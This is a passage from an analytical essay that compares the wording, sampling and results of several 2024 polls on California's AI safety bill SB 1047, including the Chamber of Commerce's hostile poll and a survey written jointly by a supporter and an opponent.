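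The release's claim that 65% supported the bill "as currently written" should also be read with caution, because only 55% called it good policy as it was when AIPI offered the option of making it less strict. The bill also changed ten days after the survey ended, when Wiener's amendments removed the Frontier Model Division.

### Whether support rose over the summer

Support for the bill was 59%, 65% and 70% in successive surveys, which looks like a rise in popularity as people learned about it. The first increase, of 6 points, could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between the first two surveys is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points.

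Between July and early August, support rose from 59% to 65% and opposition from 20% to 25%, so net support barely changed, from +39 to +40 points. The margin of error on a change in net support between these surveys is about 12 points. Among respondents who took a side, the share supporting the bill fell from 75% to 72%.

The bigger change was in the "not sure" answers, which fell from 22% to about 10%. Support for individual elements rose at the same time, from 74% to 83% for safety measures, from 73% to 83% for cybersecurity, from 73% to 82% for emergency shutdown and from 70% to 80% for liability. These increases are larger than the margin of error, but Californians' views on cybersecurity are unlikely to have shifted by 10 points in under four weeks. The second sample probably contained more people willing to give an opinion, or the survey prompted more people to give one.

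However, when AIPI asked whose arguments people agreed with more, supporters led by 57% to 16% in July and by 70% to 16% in August. Supporters gained 13 points and opponents gained none, so a general willingness to answer can't be the whole explanation. If the choices about Anthropic's amendments came earlier in the questionnaire, they may have made respondents more inclined to side with safety, but the release doesn't give the question order.

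The late August result is stronger evidence of a rise. It was 5 points higher than early August's, within the margin of error of about 6.5, but 11 points higher than July's, which exceeds the margin of √(5.2² + 4.2²), or about 6.7. The summary of the bill can't have caused the difference from July, because the opening sentence of the late August question, as quoted by The American Prospect, matches July's word for word.

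Whether opinion shifted towards the bill depends on how many people opposed it in late August. Net support can't have fallen since July, because it would have been +40 even if the other 30% had all been against the bill. If about 24% were opposed, the balance among people with an opinion was the same as in July, and support rose only because fewer people were unsure. If opposition was well under 20%, opinion had moved in the bill's favour.

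It might have, because Wiener had softened the bill on 15 August, Anthropic had dropped most of its objections, and Elon Musk had endorsed the bill shortly before the Assembly vote. But the opening summary mentioned none of this, so the news could have affected only respondents who had seen it elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, had declared in July that the poll confirmed how little the campaign against the bill had achieved. A first survey couldn't confirm that, because the only poll to compare it with was Binder's, which had asked a different question and found support 18 points higher.

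### Complaints about the surveys

The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Guardian that opponents dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for them. Lovely, whose coverage was sympathetic to SB 1047, replied that years of national polling had also found that people worry about AI, want it regulated and don't trust companies to police themselves. That makes AIPI's results more plausible, although people can want AI regulated without supporting this bill.

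For his article in The American Prospect, Lovely had also asked an unnamed Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill about AIPI's wording. The strategist thought that the late August question "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", but acknowledged that people could dispute which arguments AIPI had picked. That seems right for the July survey as well. The "fear mongering" line and the unexplained "appropriate precautions" are flaws, but the survey gave respondents who disliked the bill several reasons to say so.

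USC's September poll is a better check on AIPI's results than opinions about AIPI's wording, because the USC researchers weren't campaigning for the bill. Net support in the USC poll was +42, close to AIPI's +39 in July and +40 in early August. However, USC found total support well below the 70% in AIPI's late August survey, so that survey warrants the most caution. In *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research", and it responded by writing its September questions with an opponent of the bill.

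## The California Chamber of Commerce poll of August 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 had their own poll, for which the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely California voters online from 9 to 12 August 2024, less than a week after AIPI's second survey. In the poll, 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. Net support was −18 points, compared with the +40 AIPI had just found.

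Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at the firm, set out the results in a short memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The memo does not name a client, but the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, circulated the results and later defended the wording. Rosenblatt gave the full text of five questions and the results for every answer, whereas David Binder Research had left out the percentage opposed. Rosenblatt gave no results by party, age or region, and he called the five questions "key highlights", so there may have been others.

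The stated margin of error is ±3.09 points, which is what the formula gives for a simple random sample of 1,005 people. AIPI's surveys of about the same size had margins of around ±5 because AIPI allowed for weighting. Rosenblatt did not mention weighting or how the firm found its respondents. If the firm did weight the answers, the true margin is wider than stated. This matters little for the main result, since an 18-point lead for the opposition would be far too large to attribute to sampling error even with a margin as wide as AIPI's.

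### The questions before the bill

In response to the survey's first published question, 87% of respondents said they had heard "a lot" or "some" about artificial intelligence recently. None of the published questions asked whether they had heard of SB 1047.

The next question was whether people viewed AI positively or negatively. 33% chose "positive", 26% "negative" and 37% "neutral", while 4% didn't know. Rosenblatt summarised this as voters generally feeling positive about AI and being "excited about the opportunities" it could bring to the state, but two-thirds had not chosen "positive" and no published question was about excitement.

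Those two questions were neutrally worded, but the third, which came immediately before the one on the bill, was not. It began with California's history as a leader in high technology and added that many people believed AI would benefit consumers everywhere. It then cited an estimate by unnamed "experts" that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. After this preamble, respondents rated how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, and 42% said it was very important and another 38% somewhat important.

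The jobs figure is hard to believe. California had about 18 million payroll jobs in 2024, so 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60% in five years. Rosenblatt gave no source for it. The words "could" and "up to" make the claim difficult to disprove, but people answering an online survey had no way to judge it and would probably have taken it as a reputable forecast. The question also left out the common fear that AI will destroy jobs.

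This introduction probably lowered support for the bill in two ways. It made the possible losses look enormous before respondents had heard anything about regulation. It also got 80% of them to agree that leadership in AI mattered, and they then read in the next question that the bill could drive away "investment and jobs", the same two benefits the introduction had mentioned. Respondents who had just called AI leadership important would have felt some pressure to be consistent. To measure the effect, Bold Decision would have had to skip the jobs question for a random half of the sample, and nothing in the memo suggests that it did.

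### A new agency to control AI development

Bold Decision's question on SB 1047 described the bill in three sentences, then asked whether respondents supported or opposed "a proposal like SB 1047", given everything they had just read. None of the sentences mentioned safety, testing or catastrophic harm, so a respondent who knew nothing else about the bill would not have known why it was proposed. The sponsors' pollsters had left out the objections to the bill.

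A fair comparison sets the survey question against the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), because that version was current while the survey was running.

Bold Decision first told respondents that the bill would create a new state regulatory agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". The July text did create a new body, a Frontier Model Division within the existing Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board. A division is not quite an agency, but few voters would care about the difference. An earlier Chamber article for its members, *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill*, had similarly called it a "totally new regulatory body".

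The claim exaggerated the division's powers. The division would have reviewed developers' yearly compliance reports, advised the attorney general on possible violations, published anonymised reports of safety incidents and issued guidance on good practice. Developers would have had to consider that guidance, but would not have needed the division's permission to train or release a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the previous version, had already stressed that the bill created no licensing system.

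Still, the division would have had some power. It could have charged fees, and from 2027 it would have set the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. It would also have proposed jury instructions on how to judge a developer's safety precautions, so ignoring its guidance might have hurt a company in court. An opponent could fairly have described the division as a new regulator with influence over how companies develop AI, but "determine" suggests that officials would decide how they do it.

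### Fines on small startups

Respondents next read that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". This description of SB 1047 is false.

The July text already set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million for new models. Garrison Lovely pointed out in The American Prospect that $100 million was more than the estimated cost of any known model. A company could also come under the law by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and during the survey this rule had no dollar threshold. Senator Wiener added one of $10 million on 15 August, three days after the last interview, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, fine-tuning at the July threshold would have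 cost about $30 million.

The largest possible fine was 10% of this same spending on computing power for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

| Model | Computing cost | Largest fine, first violation | Largest fine, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest new model covered | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| A model costing twice as much | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
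| Smallest fine-tuning covered (estimate) | $30 million | $3 million | $9 million |

The last row assumes that a court would count only the cost of the fine-tuning. "Tens of millions of dollars" is therefore a reasonable figure for the fines, but it contradicts the word "small". A single fine could not exceed 30% of what the developer had spent on computing power for the model, so a company fined $20 million would have spent at least $67 million. Some companies with that much money call themselves startups, and one might have only a few dozen employees, but voters who read about small startups in a poll would have pictured something quite different.

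The bill also contained no "orders from state bureaucrats." To fine a developer, the attorney general would have had to sue it for failing to meet duties written into the bill itself. A court could have ordered a company to shut down a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

The strongest defense of the claim is that smaller companies had some reason to worry about the future. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have changed the threshold for fine-tuning, and the July text set no minimum cost below which a company was safe. Calvin presents the $10 million threshold, which no government agency could alter, as a protection for developers who build on open models. But the poll question stated what the law would do to small startups without mentioning that this depended on a regulator's future decision.

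The California Chamber of Commerce made a different argument to legislators. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on 23 August, it wrote that startups would "lose the possibility of building on the latest, more capable AI models". The argument is that large developers, fearing liability, would stop releasing models for others to use, not that startups would be fined. This prediction is debatable but serious.

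Bold Decision could have written a harsh but accurate question. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a fine for a violation that had harmed nobody. Senior executives had to certify their company's compliance under penalty of perjury. Developers had to take precautions against harm from copies of their models that other people had fine-tuned. Lovely's rebuttal did not mention the fines for harmless violations. Wiener had removed them on 15 August, before the article appeared, but they were still in the bill that respondents were judging.

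### Companies leaving California

The last sentence of the description said that, according to some people, "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could lead companies to leave the state or the country, "taking investment and jobs away from California". This is fair argument, because the pollster attributed the warning to others and opponents really were making it. In September, the Chamber and its allies told Newsom in *Request for Veto* (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024) that the bill would drive investment to technology hubs elsewhere. They thought the state had a lot to lose because 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based there.

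Respondents heard none of the good replies to this prediction. The bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could have escaped it only by giving up the Californian market, not by moving its headquarters. Researchers at leading AI companies told Lovely that the idea of an exodus was nonsense. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reported that Wiener called it a "tired" argument that people had also made against California's net neutrality law. But nobody could be certain how investors would react to a new kind of law, and a poll can fairly include a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

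The pollster attributed the claim about companies leaving the state to what "some say", though that claim needed attribution least. It presented the fines on small startups as a fact about the law, although anybody could check that claim against the text of the bill.

### Release on the day of the vote

The poll reached political readers on the morning of 28 August, the day the Assembly voted on SB 1047. In *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role*, an edition of Politico's California newsletter, Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported that both sides were using polls to try to influence Assembly members. They wrote that a plurality of voters in the Chamber's poll opposed the bill after hearing that it could push investment and jobs out of California, and they mentioned AIPI's rival figure of 70% in the next paragraph. A careful reader could tell that the opposition had followed a warning, but they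 did not mention the small startups or the 11 million jobs.

According to Lovely, the Chamber had not published the full results when the newsletter came out, and added them quietly that afternoon or evening. He obtained the wording himself and printed the question on the bill in full. An Assembly member who relied on the newsletter that morning could not have checked the wording shown to voters.

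By then the question was also out of date. Sixteen days had passed since the last interview, and the Assembly had amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The changes removed the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator mentioned first in the pollster's description. A Board of Frontier Models remained, with nine members instead of five, to oversee the Government Operations Agency's work on the bill. The Chamber knew about the amendments, because it acknowledged in its floor alert that they had addressed "certain concerns" such as the perjury penalty. It considered them inadequate, which is a legitimate view, but it still circulated a result about the earlier bill. Rosenblatt's memo, dated only "August 2024", contains no warning that the text had changed.

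Rosenblatt also claimed more in the memo than the answers support. He wrote that voters "express great concern" that bills such as SB 1047 could hamper innovation and damage jobs and the economy. In the published questions, the pollster never asked about these concerns, but raised them in the description of the proposal before asking whether respondents supported it. On a final question, respondents preferred that Washington rather than Sacramento handle AI policy, but that question was not about jobs or innovation either.

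### Whether it was a push poll

Wiener told Lovely that the question was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and described a made-up bill. The unaffiliated Democratic strategist who had commented on AIPI's question called the Chamber's "really badly biased". Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, suggested that the poll was meant to manipulate public opinion rather than measure it.

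Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the passages on financial penalties. This is a weak defence. The bill set penalties as percentages of computing costs and applied them to developers of very expensive models. Its opening section mentioned startups, saying that the state should keep AI innovation and computing power accessible to them. No passage in the July text required small startups to pay fines or obey officials' orders.

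The poll does not meet AAPOR's strict definition of a "push poll," which is what Wiener called it. Bold Decision interviewed only 1,005 people, recorded their answers, asked about more than the bill, and put its name on the results.

Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) made the same distinction in a dispute over a survey of 341 likely voters in Virginia for the American Principles Project, a conservative group. The group had asked a series of questions to test its messages and had not hidden its role. The Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers, also accepts that a serious poll can include "push" questions, even ones with incorrect information, without being campaign advocacy. The association later signed the Chamber's request for a veto, so it was not neutral about SB 1047, but its guidance covers polls in general and agrees with AAPOR's.

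Wiener called the Chamber's question a "push poll question". "Push question" would have been accurate, because the survey was a real poll with a heavily slanted question. It still fell short of AAPOR's ethical standard for message tests, because its sentence about small startups was false. The sponsors' polls, by Binder and YouGov, described the bill in flattering terms and left out a good deal, but their errors, such as limiting the bill to "California companies", were minor by comparison. Wiener also said the question described a made-up bill, which was about half right. The bill did include the regulator and the fines, but small startups would not have had to pay them.

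### What the answers can still show

The poll is poor evidence of what Californians thought of SB 1047 in August 2024, but better evidence of how the bill would have fared if voters had heard only its opponents. That is useful for campaigns to know, and it was useful for the bill's supporters, who were telling legislators that the public was firmly behind them. After being given three hostile sentences and an inflated jobs forecast, more respondents opposed the bill than supported it. Support that can disappear so easily is not settled, which fits AIPI's July finding that many people who favoured the bill did not go on to ask their legislators to vote for it.

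Both Olle and the Democratic strategist thought it significant that such a loaded question had not produced majority opposition. Their point is weakened by the survey's "neutral" option, which 26% of respondents chose. Among those who chose a side, 62% were opposed, so opposition might well have passed 50% without that option.

In the Chamber's poll, only 21% strongly opposed the bill after reading that it would fine small companies and might drive jobs away, whereas 55% strongly supported it in Binder's poll after hearing only good things. Similarly, 28% still supported the bill in the Chamber's poll, while just 12% opposed it in YouGov's national poll, which used the sponsors' description. These comparisons are rough because the surveys differed in their samples and answer options, but they suggest that people were readier to believe the case for regulating AI than the case against it.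 Some of the 28% may have been inclined to agree with any proposal, and others may have distrusted such an obviously hostile question.

The poll cannot show which of its claims reduced support for SB 1047, because Bold Decision published only one question on support, asked after all the arguments. A well-designed message test would have asked for a view both before and after the description, or given different arguments to different groups of respondents. The false claim about startups may have turned many people against the bill or hardly any. In a real campaign, supporters would have answered that claim within a day by pointing to the $100 million threshold.

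## The poll written jointly by a supporter and an opponent

While Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Daniel Colson of AIPI and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, wrote a poll about it together. In their survey, 62% of likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Because a supporter and an opponent had both accepted the wording, neither could easily blame the result on the other's choice of words. None of the earlier polls on SB 1047 had that safeguard.

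### Why a critic took part

Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. He had opposed SB 1047 from early on. In April, Ball (2024) dismissed the bill's scenarios as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law" in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. The bill then required developers to guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no "hazardous capability", and Ball also thought it very hard to guarantee that nobody would misuse a general-purpose tool.

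Ball liked some of the bill. After the veto, he told a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that transparency about safety plans was "a good idea in general for the industry". Some supporters of the bill respected him. Daniel Eth, quoted in Zvi's *AI 83 the mask comes off*, expected people to see a veto as a surrender to technology donors, but he called Ball a "good-faith opponent" and exempted him from his criticism.

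AIPI presented the joint poll as its reply to critics of earlier surveys, many of which were its own. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes it as a response to the Chamber of Commerce's poll. Both explanations may be right. By September each side had accused the other of biased polling, and another survey written by AIPI alone would have convinced few people who doubted the first three.

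AIPI credited both men with the questions and their wording, but in its release it did not specify who wrote which parts and quoted neither of them. In The Guardian, Garrison Lovely described the collaboration as a way to test "con" arguments, which suggests that Ball mainly supplied the opponents' case. The lead question fits that guess, since its argument for the bill closely follows the one in AIPI's July survey and its argument against is almost entirely new.

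AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely voters in English through online panels on 13 and 14 September. It weighted the answers by the same factors as in July and reported a margin of error of ±3.5 points. That margin implies a design effect of about 1.3, so the survey was as precise as a random sample of roughly 780 people, more than twice the equivalent figure for July. The legislature had passed the bill two weeks earlier, so its text could no longer change during polling, as it had in August.

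### The agreed question

The lead question began with the bill's number and full title, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It then listed three duties for developers of large AI models in California: "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance". According to the next sentence, the bill would also create a new state board to regulate the models and let the attorney general bring civil actions for violations.

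The poll then presented one argument from each side. Opponents argued that the bill could centralise power within the AI industry, particularly by harming open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition, innovation and even safety research. Supporters argued that people might use powerful future models for cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons, and that California must make sure developers take precautions. The argument against the bill was 37 words long and the argument for it was 39.

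The poll's description is a fair match for the bill as passed, though "regulate" somewhat overstates the supervisory role of the Board of Frontier Models. But Newsom used similar language in his veto message, which Zvi reprinted in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*. Newsom called the board a state entity that would "oversee the development of these models".

Some omissions probably lowered support for the bill, and others may have kept it from falling. Respondents did not learn that "large" meant models costing more than $100 million to train. The question also left out the shutdown requirement and protection against unsafe changes to a model after training, which is on the Carnegie Endowment's (2024) list of duties. It did not mention that developers would have to publish their safety protocols, an idea that Ball later praised.

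The new description was much drier than AIPI's July question. It dropped the references to catastrophic harm and "appropriate precautions", so danger came up only in the supporters' argument. It listed protocols, audits, certificates and a state board, which could give a voter who dislikes bureaucracy something to object to before reaching either side's argument. The new poll also dropped the claim that supporters were "fear mongering".

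Two smaller features of the question may have helped the bill. It used the bill's title, which contains the words "safe and secure", chosen by the bill's authors, whereas AIPI's July question had used only the bill's number. As with the invented organisations in Andersen and colleagues' experiment, a reassuring name may have swayed some respondents. The supporters' argument also came just before respondents had to answer, whereas in July the opponents' argument came last.

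### Support in the later questions

Respondents then said which side they agreed with more, first after fuller arguments and then with prominent backers and critics named. Support for the bill's side fell each time.

| What respondents considered | For the bill | Against | Neither | Net | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description and one argument from each side | 62% | 25% | 13% | +37 | 68% | 53% |
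| Fuller arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% | +26 | 61% | 46% |
| Arguments with named backers and critics | 48% | 33% | 19% | +15 | 50% | 47% |

The three rows measure slightly different opinions, because agreeing more with a bill's supporters is not quite the same as supporting the bill. Still, at least 14% of the sample supported SB 1047 on the lead question but did not side with its supporters on the last of these. That is nearly a quarter of the bill's original support. In July, support also fell in later questions, but so did opposition. In September, opposition rose by 8 points, which looks more like persuasion than reluctance to answer.

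In the second question, opponents repeated the argument about concentrated power and added that legislation should deal with current harms and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. In response, 28% of respondents agreed more with the opponents, compared with 16% in both AIPI's July and early August surveys, where the opposing case had been about lost innovation and fear mongering. The 12-point increase is about twice the margin of error on the difference from August. Events between the surveys may have contributed, but the simplest explanation is that the opponents' case did better because an opponent had helped write it, which is a good reason to trust this survey more than AIPI's earlier ones.

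The third question listed prominent supporters and opponents of the bill. Supporters included most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the California branch of the service employees' union SEIU. Opponents included the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organisations, and many AI startups and investors. AIPI's summary of the question does not list Google, Meta or OpenAI among the opponents. If the question also left them out, that would have helped the opponents, since voters suspicious of large technology companies might have seen those companies' opposition as a reason to support the bill.

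The results by party suggest that the names mattered. Between the first and second questions, the bill's side lost 7 points among both Democrats and Republicans. Between the second and third, it lost another 11 points among Democrats but gained 1 among Republicans. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and by then Musk was campaigning for Donald Trump, so Democratic voters had reasons to hesitate unrelated to the bill's contents.

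The third question also added new arguments, so the shift in answers cannot be attributed entirely to the names. Critics warned that burdensome regulation would stifle innovation and that vague language would hurt startups and smaller companies most. But one would expect those warnings to worry Republicans at least as much as Democrats, and Republican agreement with the bill's side barely changed. A party cue explains the pattern better and also fits Sturgis and Smith's findings on their invented bill.

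On this question, the least favourable of the three, support for the bill still led opposition by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points on that lead, but it no longer had a majority. AIPI said support remained "strong across party lines", a generous description of 50% among Democrats, 47% among Republicans and 45% among independents.

### Misuse against concentrated power

The pollsters also asked respondents directly which of the two fears contrasted in the lead question worried them more. Bad actors using AI for malicious purposes was the greater concern for 54%, while 31% chose the concentration of power in large technology companies and closed-source models, whose makers do not let others download them.

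This helps explain why the bill did well on the lead question, where the supporters' argument drew on the more common fear. The opponents' argument was also weak because it was indirect. It claimed that SB 1047 would concentrate power by cutting off small developers' access to open models. A respondent who missed that link could easily have concluded that a bill regulating large AI developers would restrain Big Tech. In Binder's poll, 66% of voters had distrusted technology companies on safety, and a warning about powerful AI companies may have given some of them a reason to support the bill.

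In the poll, 31% of respondents worried most about concentrated power but only 25% opposed SB 1047, so at least 6% had that worry and did not oppose the bill. The true share was probably larger, because some opponents of the bill must have worried more about misuse.

### How good a measurement it was

The joint poll is the best single measurement of what California voters thought of SB 1047 after hearing it explained, because an opponent had agreed to the wording, the respondents were likely voters, and the question described the final bill. AIPI published the less favorable results alongside the most favorable one and linked to the full toplines and crosstabs. USC's survey, which began the day before, had more neutral authors but no published question wording. It found net support of +42, close to the joint poll's +37.

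AIPI nevertheless controlled everything except the wording. It ran the survey, weighted the answers and wrote the release, and its account is the evidence for Ball's part in the work. Ball's agreement to the questions does not mean he agreed to the release's headline, which reported that "2.5x more voters" supported the bill than opposed it. That is accurate for the lead question, but the ratio was 1.9 with the fuller arguments and about 1.5 with the names attached. AIPI also called Ball an "anti-bill economist" in the headline, although his biography in the same release does not describe him as an economist.

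A more substantial objection concerns the argument that the lead question attributed to opponents. Ball was one critic and did not speak for the business lobby. The Chamber argued that the bill would eliminate California jobs and drive companies away. That case dominates Rosenblatt's memo, but neither point appears in the joint lead question. Most voters have probably never thought about open-source AI, though it matters a great deal to developers, whereas anyone can understand a warning about jobs.

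Some evidence suggests that the omission made little difference. AIPI's July question included warnings about red tape and companies leaving the state, and net support was +39, almost the same as in September. Republican support was 9 points higher in the joint poll than in July, which may have been because the missing warnings were the ones that appealed to conservatives. However, if Republicans made up about a quarter of each sample, the margin of error on that difference was around 12 points, so it could be due to chance.

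The July comparison is inconclusive because the description of the bill also changed. A drier description may have lowered support by about as much as leaving out the warnings raised it. Colson and Ball could have tested whether the choice of opposing argument mattered by giving half the respondents the open-source argument and the other half the one about jobs. Their result is good evidence that people would still support the bill after hearing a thoughtful critic's objection, but weaker evidence that they would have done so after hearing the Chamber's.

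### Whether opponents accepted the result

There is little sign that the bill's other opponents accepted the 62% or tried to refute it. After the veto, Lovely quoted a claim by prominent opponents that "literally no one wants this", and cited the joint poll in reply to complaints that the earlier surveys were biased. He also wrote that support in polls presenting both sides "rose over time", but it fell from 70% in AIPI's late August poll to 62% in the later joint poll, a drop larger than the margin of error on the difference.

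Supporters did not make full use of the poll either. Astral Codex Ten called it an "adversarial collaboration between both sides", meaning research designed jointly by people who disagree, though Ball was the only opponent involved. The bill's sponsors still cited Binder's higher figure of 77% in their statement after the veto, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, although they could have used a figure from a question that an opponent had helped write.

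Ball continued to oppose SB 1047. In an essay after the veto, he called it "a sweeping bill" that tried to do too much, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat. But he didn't claim that the public agreed with him. In a passage reproduced by Astral Codex Ten, he warned the bill's supporters against joining unions and other critics of technology to seek much broader regulation, though he conceded that this might be the easiest course "given public sentiment about AI". He recommended splitting SB 1047 into smaller proposals on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. The following year, SB 53 included provisions on both whistleblower protection and transparency.

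## How much of the gap the wording explains

Between May and September 2024, pollsters asked about SB 1047 in eight surveys, including the one that Colson and Ball wrote together. Net support ranged from +66 to −18 points, and both extremes came from one-sided questions.

| Poll | Paid for by | Dates in 2024 | Respondents | Question | Support | Oppose | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters | One-sided, for the bill | 77% | Not published | – |
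| AIPI, July | Not stated | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Two-sided | 59% | 20% | +39 |
| AIPI, early August | Not stated | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters | Two-sided | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber | Apparently the California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters | One-sided, against the bill | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| AIPI, late August | Not stated | Reported 28 August | Californians | Two-sided | 70% | Not reported | – |
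| YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | One-sided, for the bill | 78% | 12% | +66 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | Not stated | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Jointly written, two-sided | 62% | 25% | +37 |
| USC | Long Beach Center for Urban Politics and Policy | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters | Wording not in the release | 56.9% | 14.7% | +42 |

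Support varied with the type of question. It was 77% or 78% among people who heard only the case for the bill, between 59% and 70% among those who heard both sides, and 28% among those who heard only the case against.

The most useful comparison is between the Chamber's poll and the joint poll, because the Chamber's question was hostile to the bill, while a critic of the bill had approved the joint poll's question. Net support differed by 55 points between the two. Wording is the obvious explanation, but other differences between the polls might account for some of the gap.

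### Chance

The Chamber's stated margin of error of ±3.09 points assumes a simple random sample. AIPI's July margin of ±5.2 points accounts for weighting and implies a design effect of about 2.8.

A design effect that large suggests very uneven weights. YouGov's topline for Economic Security Project Action gives a formula in which the design effect equals 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average. YouGov's weights had a CV of 0.37, which gives a design effect of 1.14. By the same formula, AIPI's design effect of 2.8 implies a CV of about 1.35, so some of AIPI's respondents must have counted several times over and others for very little.

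Comparing each stated margin with the margin for a simple random sample of the same size shows which pollsters allowed for weighting.

| Poll | Respondents | Stated margin | Margin for a simple random sample | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | 1,000 | ±5.2 | ±3.1 | 2.8 |
| AIPI, early August | 1,000 | ±4.9 | ±3.1 | 2.5 |
| Joint poll | 1,018 | ±3.5 | ±3.1 | 1.3 |
| YouGov | 1,136 | ±3.1 | ±2.9 | 1.1 |
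| Chamber | 1,005 | ±3.09 | ±3.09 | 1.0 |
| Binder | 800 | ±3.5 | ±3.5 | 1.0 |
| USC | 1,685 | ±2.4 | ±2.4 | 1.0 |

The Chamber's pollster was not unusual in reporting the margin for a simple random sample. Binder, working for the bill's supporters, and the USC researchers, who were not campaigning on either side, did the same. Any of these three polls that used weights was less precise than its stated margin suggests. The Public Policy Institute of California's *Californians and Their Government* (2024) surveyed 1,071 likely voters in the same period and reported a margin of ±3.7 points after allowing for weighting. That implies a design effect of about 1.5, so AIPI's 2.8 is high and a figure of 1.0 is probably too low.

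These margins apply to a single percentage, whereas the 55-point gap is in net support. If a share *s* of respondents support a bill and a share *o* oppose it, the margin on net support in a simple random sample of *n* people is:

1.96 × √((*s* + *o* − (*s* − *o*)²) ÷ *n*)

For the Chamber's poll, this margin is about 5 points. If weighting reduced that poll's precision as much as it reduced the precision of AIPI's July survey, the margin rises to 8.7 points. The joint poll's margin on net support, including its design effect, is 6.0 points. The margin on the difference between the two polls is then √(8.7² + 6.0²), or about 11 points, a fifth of the actual 55-point gap. Chance could account for the whole gap only if each poll were as imprecise as a random sample of about 18 people.

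### Online panels and likely voters

Both polls interviewed likely voters online, so neither the interview method nor the type of respondent can explain the gap between their results.

The other polls also provide little evidence that online panels distort opinion on this bill. Binder's voter-file sample and YouGov's online panel showed almost the same support for almost the same description. For USC's *California House poll* (2024), the same researchers who ran its statewide poll drew random samples from the voter file in eight congressional districts that September. If they recruited their statewide sample the same way, its net result of +42 did not come from an online panel, and it is only 5 points from the joint poll's.

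Bold Decision, the firm that ran the Chamber's poll, did not say how it found its respondents, so its sample could have been unrepresentative. The most likely problem would be too many Republicans, who were less supportive of the bill. In AIPI's July survey, net support was +61 among Democrats and +11 among Republicans. Replacing Democrats with Republicans in a tenth of that sample would have lowered net support by only 5 points. Even an all-Republican sample would have given +11, which is 29 points above the Chamber's result.

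A sample can be unrepresentative in ways that party does not capture. People who join a panel may be unusually comfortable with technology, and slightly more of the Chamber's respondents viewed AI positively than negatively. But AIPI also recruited its respondents through web panels, and both of its surveys that summer for which the percentage opposed is known found net support of about +40. Bold Decision's sample would have had to be far more unusual than AIPI's to explain much of the gap.

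### Neutral answers

The Chamber's respondents could choose "neutral", and 26% did. In the joint poll, 13% took neither side. Offering "neutral" might have made the Chamber's result look worse for the bill than it was.

If the neutral respondents had instead split 71% for the bill and 29% against, as those who took a side in the joint poll did, the Chamber's result would have been about 46.5% to 53.5%. Net support would have been −7 instead of −18, so the neutral option could account for about 11 points of the gap. This assumption is generous because the neutral respondents had just read the same hostile description as everyone else. Even if all of them had supported the bill, the result would have been 54% to 46%, and net support would still have been 29 points lower than in the joint poll.

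### Dates and amendments

In the month between the two polls, Senator Wiener softened the bill in response to industry advice (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Some voters might well have preferred the new version.

The amendments can't explain the 58-point gap in net support between AIPI's survey, which ended on 5 August, and the Chamber's poll, which began on 9 August, because both came before the changes. A change in public opinion could explain the three results only if net support had fallen 58 points in about a week and recovered almost completely by the middle of September. No event in those weeks seems capable of causing such a swing.

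Net support in AIPI's polls also changed little after the amendments, from +40 before them to +37 in the joint poll afterward. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the provisions Wiener removed had probably not been holding support down. One of those provisions was the Frontier Model Division, which few of AIPI's respondents had opposed in July.

### What is left for the questions

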